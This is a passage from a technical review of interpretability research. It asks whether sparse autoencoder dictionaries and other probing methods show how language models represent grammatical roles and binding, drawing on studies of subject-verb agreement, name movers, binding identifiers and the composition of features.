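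The lower scores are not evidence against role-specific latents either. A latent that is never active scores 50%, because all its comparisons are ties. A latent that is active for the actor only as the subject of "see" would score 60% on *actor as subject*, because it is inactive on four fifths of those sentences. A low average could therefore come from unused latents, very fine splits, or latents that have no particular meaning.

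A latent with a high score may also be active when its concept is absent, because the score only requires the activation to be higher when the concept is present. In the GPT-OSS-20B dictionary, 128 of 1,024 latents are active at a time during training, so the average latent is active on one sentence in eight. A latent dedicated to one noun in one role would be active on one in 77. Comparisons between the language models and the embedding models are also unreliable, because Zhang and McCoy chose the language-model dictionaries for their feature quality and the embedding-model dictionaries for their balance of sparsity and reconstruction.

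There is some indirect evidence that these dictionaries represent roles. They explain 97% to 99% of the variance in the sentence vectors, so some latents must respond to the difference between "the actor will see the chef" and its reverse, unless that difference is a very small part of the variance. These latents need not each represent a single noun in a single role. For instance, one could respond to a whole group of occupations as subjects.

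The experiment would be much more informative if it were scored against different comparison sentences. For *actor as subject*, these could be only the sentences with the actor as object, of which the test set should have nearly 40. A role-neutral latent would then score 50% and a role-specific one close to 100%. This change would need no new training. The experiment still couldn't distinguish "subject" from "first noun", and it would provide little evidence about dictionaries trained on ordinary text, where inputs differ in much more than three words.

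### Mary and John

Makelov and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small provide better evidence that a dictionary can represent a name differently in different roles. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". John is the subject of the giving, and Mary is the indirect object. The indirect object's name comes first in half of the sentences, as it does here, and second in the other half.

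Earlier research had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 Small uses to move the relevant information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass that information to the final "to", which steers attention away from John. The *name mover* heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction.

Makelov and colleagues trained dictionaries on the vectors inside these heads, which have 64 entries each. They looked most closely at one name mover in layer 10, at its query vector on the final "to". (A head compares its query at one token with its *key* at each earlier token to decide where to attend, and then copies information from the *value* vectors there.) This query contains both names and their order. For each of 216 names, the researchers checked whether any latent matched the name as indirect object, and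 whether any latent matched it as subject. A match required an F1 score of at least 0.5. These were the results at the best sparsity setting:

| Latents in the dictionary | Names matched as indirect object | Names matched as subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81% | 5% |
| 2,048 | 82% | 5% |
| 4,096 | 84% | 9% |
| 8,192 | 85% | 10% |

This comparison can reveal role-neutral latents, which feature quality cannot. A latent that responded to Mary in both roles would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 for each role. Its F1 would be 0.67 for each, so it would count as a match in both columns. If most name latents were like this, the two columns would be nearly equal. The large gap means that most of the matching latents respond to a name much more as indirect object than as subject.

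For most names, the dictionary has a latent for one role and no clear latent for the other. This is a real difference between roles, but not a pair of latents such as *Mary as subject* and *Mary as indirect object*. The model itself represents the subject's name in this query. Removing either name's information changed the model's preference for the right answer by about 0.5, compared with an average preference of 3.3.

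Makelov and colleagues call the effect *feature occlusion* and trace it to the relative strength of the two signals. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When they subtracted a growing fraction of the indirect object's vector from the activations, the dictionaries gained subject latents and lost indirect-object latents. Artificial data with the same difference in length produced a similar imbalance. A missing latent for a role can therefore result from a modest difference in strength, and is weak evidence about whether the model represents that role.

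Grammatical role is also confounded with other properties in these sentences. The subject is always the name that occurs twice, and the indirect object is always the name that the model should produce next. Name movers in layer 9 have already started copying the answer to the final token, so the query in layer 10 may represent Mary as the upcoming word rather than as the recipient of a book, and these sentences can't be used to distinguish the two explanations.

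Dictionaries trained on web text evidently did not learn a role-specific latent for every name. Makelov and colleagues found many interpretable latents in them, but a latent often covered a group of names, and the groups overlapped. One latent in a name mover's output responded to 23 different names as indirect object. To change a name or the order of the names in the model's activations, they often had to edit 32 or more latents before they saw a clear effect. With vectors computed from labelled examples, they only had to remove one vector and add another.

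### The order of the names

At a name's first mention, before it has a role, trained dictionaries sometimes gave it different latents depending on its position. Makelov and colleagues found that latents in the value vectors of the name mover heads mostly represented the name alone. In the key vectors of the same heads, latents represented a position or a combination of name and position, such as a particular name in first place.

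This fits what the vectors do. The value supplies the name that the head copies, so position is irrelevant to it. The key helps the head find the right name, and the head has information about which position to avoid, so position matters there. Whether a token's latent is position-specific can therefore depend on which of the model's vectors the dictionary describes, and a single answer for the whole model would hide this difference.

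The combined latents don't show that the model binds names to positions. Makelov and colleagues fitted two sets of labelled vectors to the activations. The first had a vector for each name in each role, plus two for the order of the names. The second had a separate vector for each combination of name, role and order, so each name's direction could change with the order in its own way. The two sets produced almost the same reconstructions. In the second set, the difference between a name's vectors for the two orders was clearly aligned with the general order vector.

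To a good approximation, the model represents a name and its order in these heads as the sum of a part for each. If this also holds for the keys, the by-product view predicts latents for a particular name in a particular position. This result doesn't settle whether the subject and indirect object roles are also added to the name, because both sets of vectors were built on the assumption that a name in one role is unrelated to the same name in the other.

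Name order, which has two possible values, is also the attribute whose splitting led Makelov and colleagues to compare a thousand random latents with two. In the query of the layer 10 head, the dictionaries regularly used ten or more latents for name order. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same order. The sets barely overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them. Dictionaries trained with other seeds or on other samples had similar latents more often than expected by chance, so the splits aren't just training noise.

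Splits of this kind could easily be mistaken for binding. Suppose one of the ten latents is active mainly when the first name is Mary, Anna or Kate. Someone who tested only those names would conclude that it represents particular people in a particular position, although it may be an arbitrary piece of a single two-valued feature. Researchers should therefore test whether the pieces correspond to nouns at all.

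### Latents for the next word

The evidence for separate latents is strongest for a word's functional role, meaning whether the model is reading the word or about to produce it. One latent in Makelov and colleagues' dictionaries for the name mover outputs seemed to represent indirect objects whose names start with E. On ordinary web text, it was active just *before* words that start with E, usually when an earlier word also started with E. It also raised the probability of such words. "The next word starts with E" is therefore a better description of the latent than "indirect object", which is too narrow.

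Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at an answer, make the same distinction. They label some units by what they respond to and others by what they make the model say, so a unit that promotes the word "Austin" is called "say Austin". These units come from transcoders rather than sparse autoencoders. A transcoder is trained to predict the output of part of a model from its input, which favors separating inputs from outputs more than an autoencoder's training does. The graphs are therefore at best suggestive about ordinary dictionaries.

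Solinsky and Pakhomov found separate latents for two roles of the plural in sparse autoencoders they trained on the attention and feed-forward outputs of Pythia-70M. Some latents are active on a plural noun and mark it as plural. Others are active on the last token of a prompt such as "the dogs that the woman sees" and help the model choose a plural verb next.

Attention also gives a reason to expect different directions for a word the model reads and the same word when the model is about to produce it. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by a learned matrix, so a property can have one direction before this step and another after it, as Solinsky and Pakhomov point out. Echo features would arise in a similar way, but the difference here is between input and output and need not depend on who sees whom.

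The hundred or so latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues found show that a latent on one word can be about the next word, but not that "the" has different latents in different grammatical roles. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) mentions a latent in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary for "The" at the start of sentences. That latent might respond to the token rather than its position, because "The" with a capital letter is a different token from "the".

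Bhalla and colleagues argue more generally that existing dictionaries pick up local syntax better than meaning. They plotted the latent activations of a Matryoshka dictionary for Pythia-160M on exam questions, and the points clustered clearly by part of speech but hardly at all by academic subject. A dictionary sensitive to syntax could plausibly separate grammatical subjects from objects, but clustering by part of speech doesn't test this, because "actor" is a noun in both roles.

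### Latents that different entities share

Other studies have found latents that generalise widely, so dictionaries do not always tie a property to one context. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) examines one such property, whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong.

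They then looked for latents that were active on the last token of known entities but not unknown ones, or the reverse. To find general latents, they ranked each one by its worst result across the four types of entity. The best ones distinguished known from unknown entities in all four types, and in Gemma 2 2B they were mainly in the middle layers, from about layer 9. One was active on LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on invented counterparts, such as a player called Wilson Brown and a film called *20 Angry Men*.

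The entities in the example sentences also have different grammatical roles. LeBron James is the subject of "When was the player LeBron James born?", *12 Angry Men* is part of the object in "I just watched the movie 12 Angry Men", and San Francisco follows a preposition. The latent for known entities is active in all three, so it is not limited to one grammatical role. But each example uses a different entity, and the latent represents familiarity rather than identity. A dictionary could therefore have one latent for "known" and still use separate latents for LeBron James as subject and as object.

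*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* comes closer to identifying fillers and roles. It groups latents that are active together on a handful of prompts about countries, and finds that some groups represent a country and others a relation. Removing a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying one made the model answer for a different country or relation. Amplifying a country group and a relation group together changed both. Most country groups were present from the first layer, while the relation groups were mostly in later layers.

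Recombining countries and relations in this way would be hard if the dictionaries only had latents for a specific country in a specific relation, so the result is evidence against the idea that dictionaries must use a separate latent for every combination. It doesn't test whether a country keeps its latents when it changes roles, because the country is normally what the question is about in such tasks. Comparing each country's latents in "France invades Spain" and "Spain invades France" would test that. Even if some latents ignored role, the dictionary could also contain role-specific ones.

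### Plural subjects in two kinds of clause

The experiments of Solinsky and Pakhomov come closest to using minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one respect. They compared prompts such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites", which differ only in the number of the main subject. Other prompts varied the number of the embedded clause's subject, here "dog". The results therefore show whether the model marks plurals the same way in these two grammatical roles.

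At the noun itself, it largely seems to. Three latents in the first layer made the model prefer plural verbs when the researchers switched them on at a singular noun that was the main subject. A quick search based on gradients, which estimates the effect of very small changes, suggested that only one of the three mattered for embedded subjects. When the researchers switched on the other two at full strength, they also had a strong effect there. The apparent split by role came from the search method. (The first layer is also where a latent is least likely to depend on role.)

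Signs of separation appear at the end of the prompt. A latent in the fifth of the model's six layers followed the grammatical number of the embedded subject, not that of the main subject. This could be a latent for *plural embedded subject*, but it might instead respond to the embedded verb, which comes last in these prompts and shows the same number. In "the dogs that the woman sees", for example, "sees" is enough to show that the embedded subject is singular.

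A different latent, in the last layer, is harder to explain this way. It was active on "sees" in the same prompt and helped select a plural verb. Its activation depended heavily on a plural latent at "dogs". Neither the nearest noun nor the current verb is plural, so the latent must depend on information about the main subject. It is unclear whether the latent represents that subject's role or just the plural verb that should follow, since the main subject determines the verb.

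Number is a property of nouns, and these prompts never move a noun from one role to another. None of the studies in this section reports how a dictionary's latents change when the same noun changes role and the other words stay the same. Zhang and McCoy's sentences already contain such pairs, so their dictionaries could be tested at the full stop. For dictionaries trained on ordinary text, a good first test would compare the latents at the second noun in "the chef will see the actor" and "the chef will be seen by the actor". By that point, a left-to-right model has processed the words that determine who sees whom.

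## Whether models use role information in the form that latents show

If a latent responded only to the actor as subject, that would show that the activations contain this combination. The language model might still ignore it. Three claims about role information need separate evidence:

- **The role can be decoded.** Someone with access to the activations can tell whether the actor sees the chef or the chef sees the actor.
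- **A direction can steer answers about the role.** Adding a vector to the activations makes the model more likely to name the actor as the one who sees.
- **The model computes with the role.** The model itself relies on this information when it chooses a name or a verb.

Researchers train linear probes on labelled activations to test whether a role can be decoded from them. A probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, as a latent's encoder does, but the encoder learns its weights without labels.

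Activation patching comes closer to testing what information the model uses. Researchers run the model on one text, save the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, and insert it at the same place while the model processes a second text. If the model gives the answer that fits the first text, the inserted vector carried information that the answer depends on. Patching a whole vector does not show which direction within it affected the answer.

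### Sentence similarity follows syntax

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" with altered versions. Some versions changed the syntax but kept the roles ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), and others reversed the roles but kept the syntax ("the author saved the lawyer"). The researchers measured the cosine similarity between whole-sentence vectors in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B.

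In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was usually closer to the original than the passive was. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, where it held for an estimated 77% to 91% of sentences. People who rated the same pairs judged the passive to be more similar to the original.

This result shows how much of the vector depends on roles, but not whether the vector contains role information. Suppose a sentence vector has three perpendicular parts, with squared lengths of 9 for the words, 4 for the syntax and 1 for the roles. Reversing the roles flips the sign of the last part, so the cosine with the original is (9 + 4 − 1)/14 = 0.86. Putting the sentence in the passive replaces the syntax part with a perpendicular one of the same length, so the cosine is (9 + 0 + 1)/14 = 0.71. The reversed sentence is closer to the original than the passive is, yet a probe that reads the role part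 would identify the agent every time.

Denning and colleagues therefore also looked for role information in any subset of the vector's entries. They used 1,200 sentences about giving, with 12 structures such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". A linear classifier was trained to predict, from the difference between two sentence vectors, whether the same person was the giver in both. On structures not seen in training, its accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, in GPT-2, reached between 59% and 67%.

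That is weak evidence that the information is missing, because the classifier had to work for 50 sets of sentences at once. If the model binds each noun to its role with a matrix, as in the additive scheme, then swapping nouns 1 and 2 changes the sentence vector by

$$(A_{\text{agent}} - A_{\text{patient}})(f_1 - f_2).$$

The direction of this change depends on the nouns, so a role could be easy to read for any given pair of nouns but hard to read with one classifier for all pairs.

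Some of BERT's attention heads did much better. A classifier using only the best head's attention weights between the main words reached 79%. In that head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient in most structures, whatever their grammatical positions. Denning and colleagues tested heads only in BERT, because their method needs attention in both directions. They did not test whether the head affects the model's predictions. A dictionary trained on activation vectors does not directly describe attention weights, because the weights are not part of those vectors.

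### Roles outside the part that reads as words

Dawlah and colleagues addressed all three claims in one study of Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They examined the *J-space*, a small part of the activation that researchers can translate into words. The method assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token. The J-space part of an activation is the best approximation of that activation using only a few of these directions (16 in the probing experiments).

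For each model they used 2,400 sentences in groups of four, which put the same noun in both roles and both positions. After each sentence they asked a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two nouns as the answer. One group gave these results, where a positive number means that the model favoured the doctor:

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
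|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | agent | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | patient | −2.38 |

The sign depends on role, not word order. This design distinguishes agents from first nouns, which Zhang and McCoy's single template could not do.

Linear probes predicted the noun's role almost perfectly from the full activation at the end of the sentence. They did nearly as well with the J-space part removed, but poorly on that part alone.

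| What the probe could read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Activation without its J-space part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

A model may not always use a role that a probe can decode. Qwen3.6-27B named the right noun in only 79% of cases, although a probe could decode the role in 99%.

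These scores come from probes tested on the same noun pairs they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs, such as doctor/nurse and teacher/student, and tested them on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence dropped to 28%, well below chance. The formula above explains why a probe might not transfer, since the direction of the change depends on the nouns. It does not explain a score below chance, which they attribute to how they set up the probe.

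At the noun's own token, probes on the full activation transferred a little, with accuracies of 59% to 64%. A noun that comes first has the same vector in the active and the passive, so no probe at this token can exceed 75% on those sentences. But probes on 16 random dimensions did about as well (58% to 71%), so it is hard to say how strong the shared role signal is.

The researchers next steered the model by adding a role direction for a noun to its activations. They looked for the direction that most increased the model's preference for that noun as the answer, so this method made some success likely. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards "agent" raised the log-odds by 0.94 and pushing towards "patient" lowered them by 0.99, while a random direction had almost no effect.

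Comparing the effects of such a push across the rows of the doctor table can show whether it changes the role or only the answer. The agent rows average 8.56 and the patient rows −1.69, a gap of about 10.3. A push that merely favours the word "doctor" raises all four rows equally and leaves the gap unchanged. A push that makes the model treat the doctor as the agent should narrow the gap by raising the patient rows much more, because the doctor is already the agent in the other rows. In all three models, the gap changed no more than it did when the researchers pushed along the direction for a noun that was not in the sentence.

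The pushes may have been too weak to show an effect on roles. To check their editing method, the researchers swapped the J-space components of two nouns, such as "doctor" and "nurse". This should have changed the model's answers, but it shifted the probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

Finally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at a single token. Removing them at the end of the sentence did not specifically harm role answers in any model. Removing them at the noun cut Gemma-3-27B-IT's role accuracy from 99% to 74%, though the model still matched people to professional descriptions 92% of the time. Removing ten random directions had almost no effect. Qwen3.6-27B barely changed. Gemma-3-12B dropped from 88% to 74% on roles, but its answers to the other questions also got worse, so they did not count this as damage specific to roles.

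The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT does not show that the model stores the role at the noun. When the doctor comes first in an active or passive sentence, the vector at "doctor" cannot contain the role yet. Removing part of that vector may instead take away something that later tokens use to link the doctor to the event.

Each J-space direction corresponds to a single vocabulary token and is derived from its effect on the output, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its directions by reconstructing activations. No vocabulary token means "doctor as agent", so it is unsurprising that the J-space part of the activation carries little information about roles. A sparse autoencoder could have latents for roles in the rest of the activation, where the probes found role information, but Dawlah and colleagues did not test a sparse autoencoder.

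### Changing the subject without changing the role

Zhang and McCoy used patching to test whether tensor product structure affects a model's behaviour. One of their prompts was "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". The other had "actor" in place of "linguist". Ordinary patching copies an activation from one prompt into the other. They compared this with a constructed patch, which starts from a real activation for one prompt and uses the fitted formula to compute what it would be with the other subject:

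$$h_{\text{actor}} = h_{\text{linguist}} - A_{\text{subject}}\,(f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}).$$

They patched every layer at each of 14 token positions and measured how far each patch moved the model towards the other prompt's answer. The constructed patches had almost the same effects as ordinary ones, with correlations of 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.99991 for GPT-OSS-20B. The average difference in effect was at most 0.0014. Both methods also showed the information moving from the subject's token in early layers to the final token in late ones.

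The match is closer than the formula's fit to whole activations at the full stop. This is possible because the constructed patch keeps most of a real activation and uses the formula only for the difference between two words.

However, the prompts vary only the subject word and never the role: "linguist" and "actor" are both subjects, and "student" is always the object. The formula therefore only has to supply one vector for replacing "linguist" with "actor". A model with an unrelated direction for every noun in every role would also have such a vector, as would a model that added up its words without any roles. The correlations show that the constructed patches reproduce the effect of changing a word, but they are not evidence that the model uses tensor products, or even roles.

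A patch between "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would be a better test. The nouns are the same, so a plain sum predicts no difference at the full stop. The binding formula predicts a difference of

$$(A_{\text{subject}} - A_{\text{object}})(f_{\text{actor}} - f_{\text{chef}}).$$

If adding this vector made the model reverse its answer about who sees whom, that would show that the model relies on the binding.

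In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, researchers edited a language model's activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", changing the role of "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Both sentences contain the same words, so a sum of word representations without roles cannot explain the change in behavior. The result is the best evidence among these studies that a language model computes with bound roles, although the edit concerns which noun an adjective describes, not who did what to whom. The researchers also computed the edit from a formula with hand-chosen roles, without using a dictionary.

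### Units that the model depends on

Research on subject-verb agreement gives an example of stronger evidence that models use role information. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are" and tested parts of the model in two ways. *Necessity* is the share of this preference that disappears when they replace a part's activations with their average. *Sufficiency* is how far the preference moves towards the plural when they replace a part's activations with those from the sentence with a plural subject.

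Suppose the preference for "is" is +3.5 after "the key to the cabinet" and −3.5 after "the keys to the cabinet". If replacing a group of neurons' activations with their averages reduces the singular preference to 0.7, the group's necessity is 2.8/3.5, or 80%. If inserting the group's plural activations into the singular phrase changes the preference to −1.4, its sufficiency is 4.9/7, or 70%. A group that merely correlates with grammatical number would score close to zero on both.

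In Pythia-1B, 18 neurons and one attention head accounted for most of the agreement behaviour. The same components also accounted for agreement in sentences with relative clauses and in examples from Wikipedia. This shows that the model uses the grammatical number of a particular noun, but the subject is also the first noun in the test sentences, so the model could be selecting it by position.

Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuits built from ordinary neurons were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder latents. The agreement circuit in Pythia-1B also changed during training, using two attention heads early on and a different one later, while the model's agreement behaviour stayed much the same.

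Units that respond to a role are not always useful to the model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found neurons that respond selectively to semantic roles in models with 0.4 million to 57 million transformer parameters. Switching off the neurons that respond to agents hurt the smaller models but improved the larger ones. A role-specific latent needs the same kind of test, because its selectivity does not show whether removing it would help, hurt or make no difference.

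### Binding by identifier

The proposals so far assume that the subject role has a fixed effect on a noun's vector. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) describes another possibility, in which the model gives linked items matching tags called binding identifiers.

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui) uses the example of a text in which Box Z holds coffee, Box M a stone and Box H a map. A model with binding identifiers would add one tag to its vectors for "coffee" and "Box Z", a second to "stone" and "Box M", and a third to "map" and "Box H". It would then identify the contents of Box Z by finding the item with the matching tag. If researchers swapped the tags on "coffee" and "stone", the model should answer that Box Z contains the stone.

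Wattenberg and Viégas express the idea with a matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ that extracts the tag from a token's vector. Two tokens with vectors $t_1$ and $t_2$ belong together if

$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2 .$$

The same system could represent who sees whom. In one text, "actor" and the role of seer might share the first tag, while "chef" and the role of person seen share the second. In another text, "actor" and the role of seer might share the second tag. There would then be no fixed direction for *actor as subject*, and so no latent for it. A dictionary might contain a role-neutral latent for "actor" even though the model tracks the actor's role.

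The link also depends on two tokens, whereas a dictionary describes one token's vector at a time. A latent for the first tag could be active at both "coffee" and "Box Z", but neither activation alone would show that the two are linked. Wattenberg and Viégas add that tags only need to differ from one another within a text. If the tags are otherwise random, they form no clusters, and a sparse autoencoder or an ordinary probe may find no useful signal.

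The tags in real models seem less arbitrary than that. Feng and Steinhardt obtained working tags by averaging activations, which would be difficult if every text used new ones. Random vectors did not work as tags, but points between working tags, or further out along the same line, often did. The model confused tags that were too close together. These results suggest that tags occupy a continuous subspace. A sparse autoencoder might cover such a subspace with latents that have no individual meaning and change with the random seed, like the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

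A recent version of the swapping test separates the tag from the entity. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives a model two pairs of entities and attributes, then asks about one entity. The researchers use half of the entities to estimate the average tag for the first and second pair, then swap these tags at the question for entities from the other half. If the answer changes to the other pair's attribute, the tag works for entities that weren't used to estimate it. Such a tag would mark "first pair" or "second pair", and a dictionary could represent it with an ordinary latent.

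Models also use more than order-based tags to find entities. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Finding an entity by its position worked well near the beginning and end of a list but became unreliable in the middle. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds Ann in "Ann loves pie" through the word "pie", and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to Ann. A sentence with only two nouns has no middle, so position could be enough for "the actor will see the chef". A latent that seems to represent *subject* in such sentences may instead represent the first entity.

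Most of this evidence concerns links between entities and attributes, such as boxes and their contents. It does not establish that models bind agents and patients to events in the same way.

### Why the best detector may be a poor control

Even when a latent detects a role reliably and the model does use that role, changing the latent may have little effect on the model's behaviour. Wattenberg and Viégas explain why with a hypothetical layer that copies information from the previous token. If $t_i$ is the vector at token $i$ before this layer, the vector after it is

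$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}.$$

Let $v$ be the direction for toxic content. After the copying step, $v$ represents toxicity in the current token and $Av$ represents toxicity in the previous one. $v$ and $Av$ are echo features, which are two directions for the same concept.

Suppose researchers train a probe only on the last token of each prompt, and this token is always a harmless word such as "the". The current token is never toxic, so the probe learns to read the previous one:

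$$Q(x) = \langle x,\, Av\rangle .$$

It may detect toxicity perfectly on these prompts. The natural way to make the model less toxic would be to subtract $Av$ from its activations. But later layers may give more weight to the current token. Let $p$ and $q$ be the strengths of $v$ and $Av$, and suppose that the model's tendency to produce a toxic word is $3p + q$. At a token where both strengths are 1, the tendency is 4. Removing $Av$ lowers it only to 3, while removing $v$ lowers it to 1. In general, the best change has the form

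$$\tilde t = t - c_1 v - c_2 Av ,$$

with different values for $c_1$ and $c_2$. These values depend on how later layers use the two directions, which the probe's training data do not reveal.

Similarly, a latent at the verb might reliably show that the actor is the subject, while the model answers questions by attending to the token "actor" itself. Editing the latent would then leave the answers unchanged, even though the latent is accurate and the model uses the role. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the information.

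Dawlah and colleagues fitted a role direction in two ways that reflect this difference. To tell the roles apart, they subtracted the average activation for patients from the average for agents. They also followed the gradient of the model's answer to find a direction that would change it. Only the gradient direction shifted the answers, but the other direction may have failed because it was unstable, since it varied too much from sample to sample to pass their stability check.

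Sparse autoencoders add a further complication because each latent has one direction for detecting a feature and another for reconstructing the model's activations. Researchers usually steer with the decoder direction, which training optimizes for reconstruction rather than for its effect on the model's output.

Dawlah and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment that replaces a token's activation with the one from the same token in a sentence with the opposite roles. This would show how much changing the role at that token can alter the answer. Researchers could then change only the role-specific latents and see how much of the effect remains.

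## Reading combined meanings from latents, and training methods meant to help

A dictionary would be easiest to read if its latents added up. The latents for "yellow shovel" would be those for "yellow" plus those for "shovel". At "actor" in "the actor will see the chef", a latent for "actor" and a latent for *subject* would together show that the actor is the subject. Splitting and absorption prevent this, because a latent for the combination replaces the latents for its parts. Researchers have measured how far latents are from adding up, and have changed how dictionaries are trained in several ways to bring them closer.

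### A yellow shovel

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested the rule on whole sets of active latents. On artificial data with 70 known features, the rule held closely for sufficiently wide dictionaries. When two features occurred together, the set of active latents was nearly the union of the sets for each feature alone.

Language models gave a different result. In 200 series of sentences, the researchers compared a plain sentence such as "This is a shovel" with "This is a yellow shovel" and with versions that had up to five adjectives. They counted only the latents on the noun's tokens that stopped being active when they added adjectives. If 50 latents are active on the plain noun and 30 of them are still active when "yellow" is added, the loss is 40%. Losses were typically between 20% and 60%. They grew with the number of adjectives and were often larger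 in later layers. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A strict top-k dictionary can't avoid such losses, because it has to drop one latent for every new one, but other types of dictionary had them too. Absorption, in which a latent for yellow tools, say, takes over from a latent for shovels, is probably only part of the explanation, because Matryoshka dictionaries have much less of it and still lost latents in much the same way.

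When the researchers applied the same dictionary to earlier layers, about 60% of the latents that disappeared in the middle layers were active, usually on the noun itself. By the layer where these latents became inactive, the encoder's input to most of them at the noun was close to zero rather than strongly negative. The model may have finished using the information by then or moved it elsewhere, which a dictionary for a single layer can't show.

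Some latents counted as lost are working correctly. For example, a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should stop firing when "yellow" comes in between. The experiment shows that a noun's latents depend heavily on context, but it doesn't show that the dictionary fails to represent the shovel.

If one adjective can switch off a fifth or more of a noun's latents, researchers should expect the active latents for "actor" to differ somewhat between subject and object, whether or not the model represents roles. To test for roles, they would need to compare that difference with the effect of a change that keeps the role the same, such as replacing "the actor" with "the famous actor".

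### Combinations left out of training

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, checking whether a classifier that reads a dictionary's latents still works on combinations of features that never occurred in training.

The artificial data had more features than dimensions. The simplest version has three features, and the task is to decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. The training data contain features 1 and 2 together, and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Because feature 1 always comes with feature 2, a classifier can do well in training by relying partly on feature 2. The test then presents feature 1 with feature 3. A detector for "actor" has a similar problem if actors appear only as subjects in its training examples and it then has to recognise one as an object.

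The researchers compared classifiers on sparse autoencoder latents with linear probes on the raw activations. They also tried *sparse coding*, an older method that has no encoder and searches for the best few latents separately for each input.

- With the true feature directions, sparse coding led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the task is solvable.
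- When sparse coding had to learn the directions itself, accuracy was 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the probe. With many more features it fell behind the probe.
- Autoencoder latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size, and more training data did not help.

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's decoder directions and replaced its encoder with the search. The results barely improved, so they concluded that the main problem is the directions, many of which point far from the true ones.

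The sparsity penalty is unlikely to be the whole reason, because sparse coding minimises the same kind of L1 loss and recovered the features almost perfectly with 100 features and 1,000 examples. The features' strengths vary independently in these data, which is close to the condition under which Peng and colleagues expect a dictionary to recover atoms. Part of the problem therefore probably comes from how an autoencoder learns its directions.

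The probe fails for a different reason, which is that a typical activation vector has too few dimensions for a linear readout. It has about 4,000. If 100 of a million features are present at once, then ignoring constant factors, a linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions to recover them, while about 920 are enough for a nonlinear method.

All tests with new combinations of concepts used artificial data, because no public benchmark withholds such combinations in natural language. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, the probe 95.6% and a top-k autoencoder 94.6%.

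Researchers could use Zhang and McCoy's sentences to build the missing benchmark for roles. They would train a dictionary on data that excludes sentences with *scientist* as the subject, then test it on such sentences. If the dictionary has separate latents for *scientist* and *subject*, it could represent the noun's token with those two latents. If it has learned only noun-role pairs, it would have no latent for the new pair, and its reconstruction error should rise.

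### Latents that are active together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that are often active on the same tokens, in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. In some groups, the meaning of a combination follows from its parts. One Gemma group is active on "of" in phrases of quantity. A central latent is active in all of these phrases, and other latents are also active in phrases such as "some of" and "all of". The phrase tends to be one like "many of" when the "some of" latent is the stronger of those two, and one like "almost all of" when the "all of" latent is stronger.

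Another group of eight latents is in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Seven each respond to one day of the week, and the eighth, in combination with the others, marks day names that have no space before them. For example, "Friday" without a space activates the Friday latent and the eighth latent about equally. Inspecting the latents one at a time would be misleading, because the eighth looks like a second latent for Tuesday.

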